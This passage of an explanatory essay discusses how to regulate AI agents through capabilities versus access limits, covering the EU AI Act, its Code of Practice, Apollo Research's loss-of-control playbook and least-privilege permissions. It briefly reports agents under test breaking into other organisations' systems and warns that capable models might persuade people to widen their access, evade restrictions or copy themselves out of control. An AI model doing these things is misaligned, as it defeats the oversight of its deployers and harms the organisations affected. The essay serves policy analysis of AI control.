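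*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a more practical scheme from Singapore's government technology agency. Organisations list what an agent can do instead of which tools it has, because several search tools may allow the same action, one tool for the code-hosting service GitHub may allow many, and rules for every tool would soon be out of date. The list includes code execution, payments and official messages to outsiders, so an agent that can send email isn't treated as harmless merely because it can't run code. But the items overlap, since an agent that can run code on a networked computer may also be able to do several of the others.

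### What the European rules count

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can do many distinct tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". This definition fits the view that an agent's range of strategies comes from its knowledge. The Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for deciding which models carry that risk.

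Some of the criteria concern what a model can access. *Recital 111* says the European Commission should make an overall assessment that considers, among other things, the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". In its answers to questions about AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive in the designation", and cites point (e) of Annex XIII.

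Listing tools as a property of a model is a little odd, because thousands of companies may connect the same model to different tools. The criterion makes most sense for tools that the provider supplies with the model. A customer who later adds a shell changes the agent, but the classification still applies to the model, and the provider still has the resulting duties. The Act deals with particular uses separately, through its rules for high-risk AI systems, which can apply to an agent.

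The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's text of *Article 51* as of 27 July still includes the classification of models with systemic risk. The Commission had expected the requirements for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

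Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers identifying systemic risks have to consider a model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances. This is close to the framework of Sharkey and colleagues.

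The Code also affects how companies test their models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires tests to match both "the model's expected use context" and the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Companies can do this by adjusting the tools and software around the model, among other things. Testing a model without tools would therefore not be enough if the company expects customers to use it with a shell. The requirement is harder to apply when customers find uses that nobody expected.

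### The case for regulating access

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, recommend limiting AI systems' means of action because regulators can do this without first determining what the systems can do. They found no consensus on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, what smaller skills make up those capabilities, or what level of each would be dangerous. Regulators can already prohibit agents from creating cloud accounts, but they can't apply a rule based on a dangerous level of capability until researchers establish that level.

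Their approach covers three things that a deployer can change: the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions. The context is how the system is used in a particular setting. For example, a model that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps to select targets. Affordances are what the system can technically use, and permissions determine what it may do with them. An agent might be able to read a social media site but not be permitted to post there.

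Stix and colleagues want the deployer to ask whether the task requires each affordance, and then to consider every action that affordance would make possible. Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, an established rule in computer security that gives each user only the access the job needs. Someone at the spare-parts company could use this rule to work out that an agent that only reorders stock doesn't need a shell, without knowing anything about neural networks.

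Regulating access has other advantages. An inspector can check whether a computer has a route to the internet, and as we saw with Rice's theorem, the lack of one can rule out some behaviour without any analysis of the agent's programs. The deployer can also withdraw access when something goes wrong, whereas nobody can withdraw a model from everyone who has downloaded it. Revoking access prevents further actions through that route, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or starting a program on someone else's computer.

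The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the AI model "a decidedly suboptimal regulatory target", because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. A regulator who approved each model separately could miss what the combined system can do.

### Why access limits may not last

Limiting an agent's access reduces its usefulness along with its risk. In the office experiment, replacing restricted programs with a shell raised scores considerably, so a company that refuses its agents a shell may be giving up an advantage. Stix and colleagues expect the pressure to grant more access to grow as AI systems improve. Even if deployers are careful at first, they may later add affordances and permissions to save money or keep up with a competitor. An approval based on what the agent could originally do would then be out of date.

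Sharkey and colleagues propose auditing any change that widens a system's affordances, including changes to its tools, its safeguards or the number of people who can use it. They also recommend releasing a system in stages, with an audit before each one. This could work for a model that stays on its provider's computers. If people can download the model, they can connect it to a shell without telling anyone. An auditor would therefore have to judge it before release, assuming the widest access users are likely to give it.

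The Carnegie Endowment also objects that regulating uses can be as burdensome as regulating models, or more so. The rules fall first on the companies that use AI, but they can also hold back development because compliance costs discourage those companies from adopting AI.

An agent may also be able to do more than its declared list of actions suggests. In the experiment by Bechard and colleagues, the business platform ran a script for an agent that had only fixed tools. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

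Restrictions on an agent can be weaker than they look, depending on how the deployer enforces them. If a social media site rejects every attempt to publish from the agent's account, the restriction is part of the interface. If the deployer only tells the agent in the prompt not to publish, the agent still can, and the deployer is relying on the model to obey.

A more capable model makes all these problems worse. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might persuade people to give them more access or get around restrictions in ways nobody foresees. Sharkey and colleagues add that very capable models are more attractive to thieves and might be better at copying themselves out of a company's control. An agent's access may therefore grow with its capability, even if nobody decides to allow it more actions. This is a good reason to examine the model as well, but access limits can still help.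 A restriction that a strong model could evade may still stop a weaker one, or stop the strong one from doing harm by accident.

### Do language-model agents differ in kind?

Language-model agents may need rules of their own if they differ in kind from earlier algorithms. If they differ only in degree, regulators could place them on the same scales as older systems, with stricter rules for systems that rank higher.

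Knowledge alone doesn't make an agent open-ended. If it did, it would do so on any interface, but the kitchen robot couldn't call a cleaner. GenProg also found the unplanned strategy of deleting the answers without knowing anything about files or tests. Knowledge may still have created a break between kinds of agents. The strongest evidence for this is that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 two levels above AlphaGo in generality, although ChatGPT-3.5 can only write text. But some agents fall in between, such as Yao's text-game agent, which used a language model but couldn't transfer what it learned to new games.

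Some earlier systems, such as GenProg and the agents in OpenAI's Universe, had fairly wide access, but none became anything like today's agents. This is evidence against another answer, that the break came from interfaces, which people could also have given to earlier systems. If the interface were enough, connecting PushGP to a shell should produce such an agent now. The experiment would be worth trying in a sealed environment, but without intermediate rewards, PushGP would probably find only very short strategies.

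It is also hard to infer cause and effect from the history, because people tend to give systems wide access when the systems can use it. A chess program, for example, would have had no use for a shell. Language-model agents may have such open interfaces partly because their knowledge made such interfaces worth building.

The remaining answer is that agents differ by degree on two scales, knowledge and interface, and that the difference becomes very large when both are high. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent has the same chance of getting each step of a strategy right, must get every step right and can afford 1,000 attempts on average. This table shows the longest strategy it can expect to complete:

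| Chance of getting each step right | Longest strategy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 step |
| 50% | 9 steps |
| 90% | 65 steps |
| 99% | 687 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% would look like a modest improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest strategy more than ten times as long. The agent doesn't become a different kind of system at any point in the table. Real agents can notice a mistake and correct it without starting again, so the exact numbers don't apply to them. The interface determines what a long strategy can accomplish. An agent that takes 687 correct steps could build a working business through a shell, but through the order form it would only place 687 sensible orders.

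The experiments that varied both the model and the interface fit this answer better than the other two. For example, a terminal raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro more than that of the weaker Gemma-4-31B, although success rates are only indirect evidence about the range of strategies. The answer is somewhat hard to refute, since people can describe almost any difference as a large difference of degree. It would be less plausible if some important ability were completely absent from a series of models and then appeared with no partial successes in between.

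If the answer is right, a regulator can't approve a set of tools once and for all. Sharkey and colleagues say that a system needs more auditing as either its absolute capabilities or its affordances increase. A company that switches to a much stronger model but keeps the same tools may therefore need a new audit as much as a company that gives its agent a command shell.
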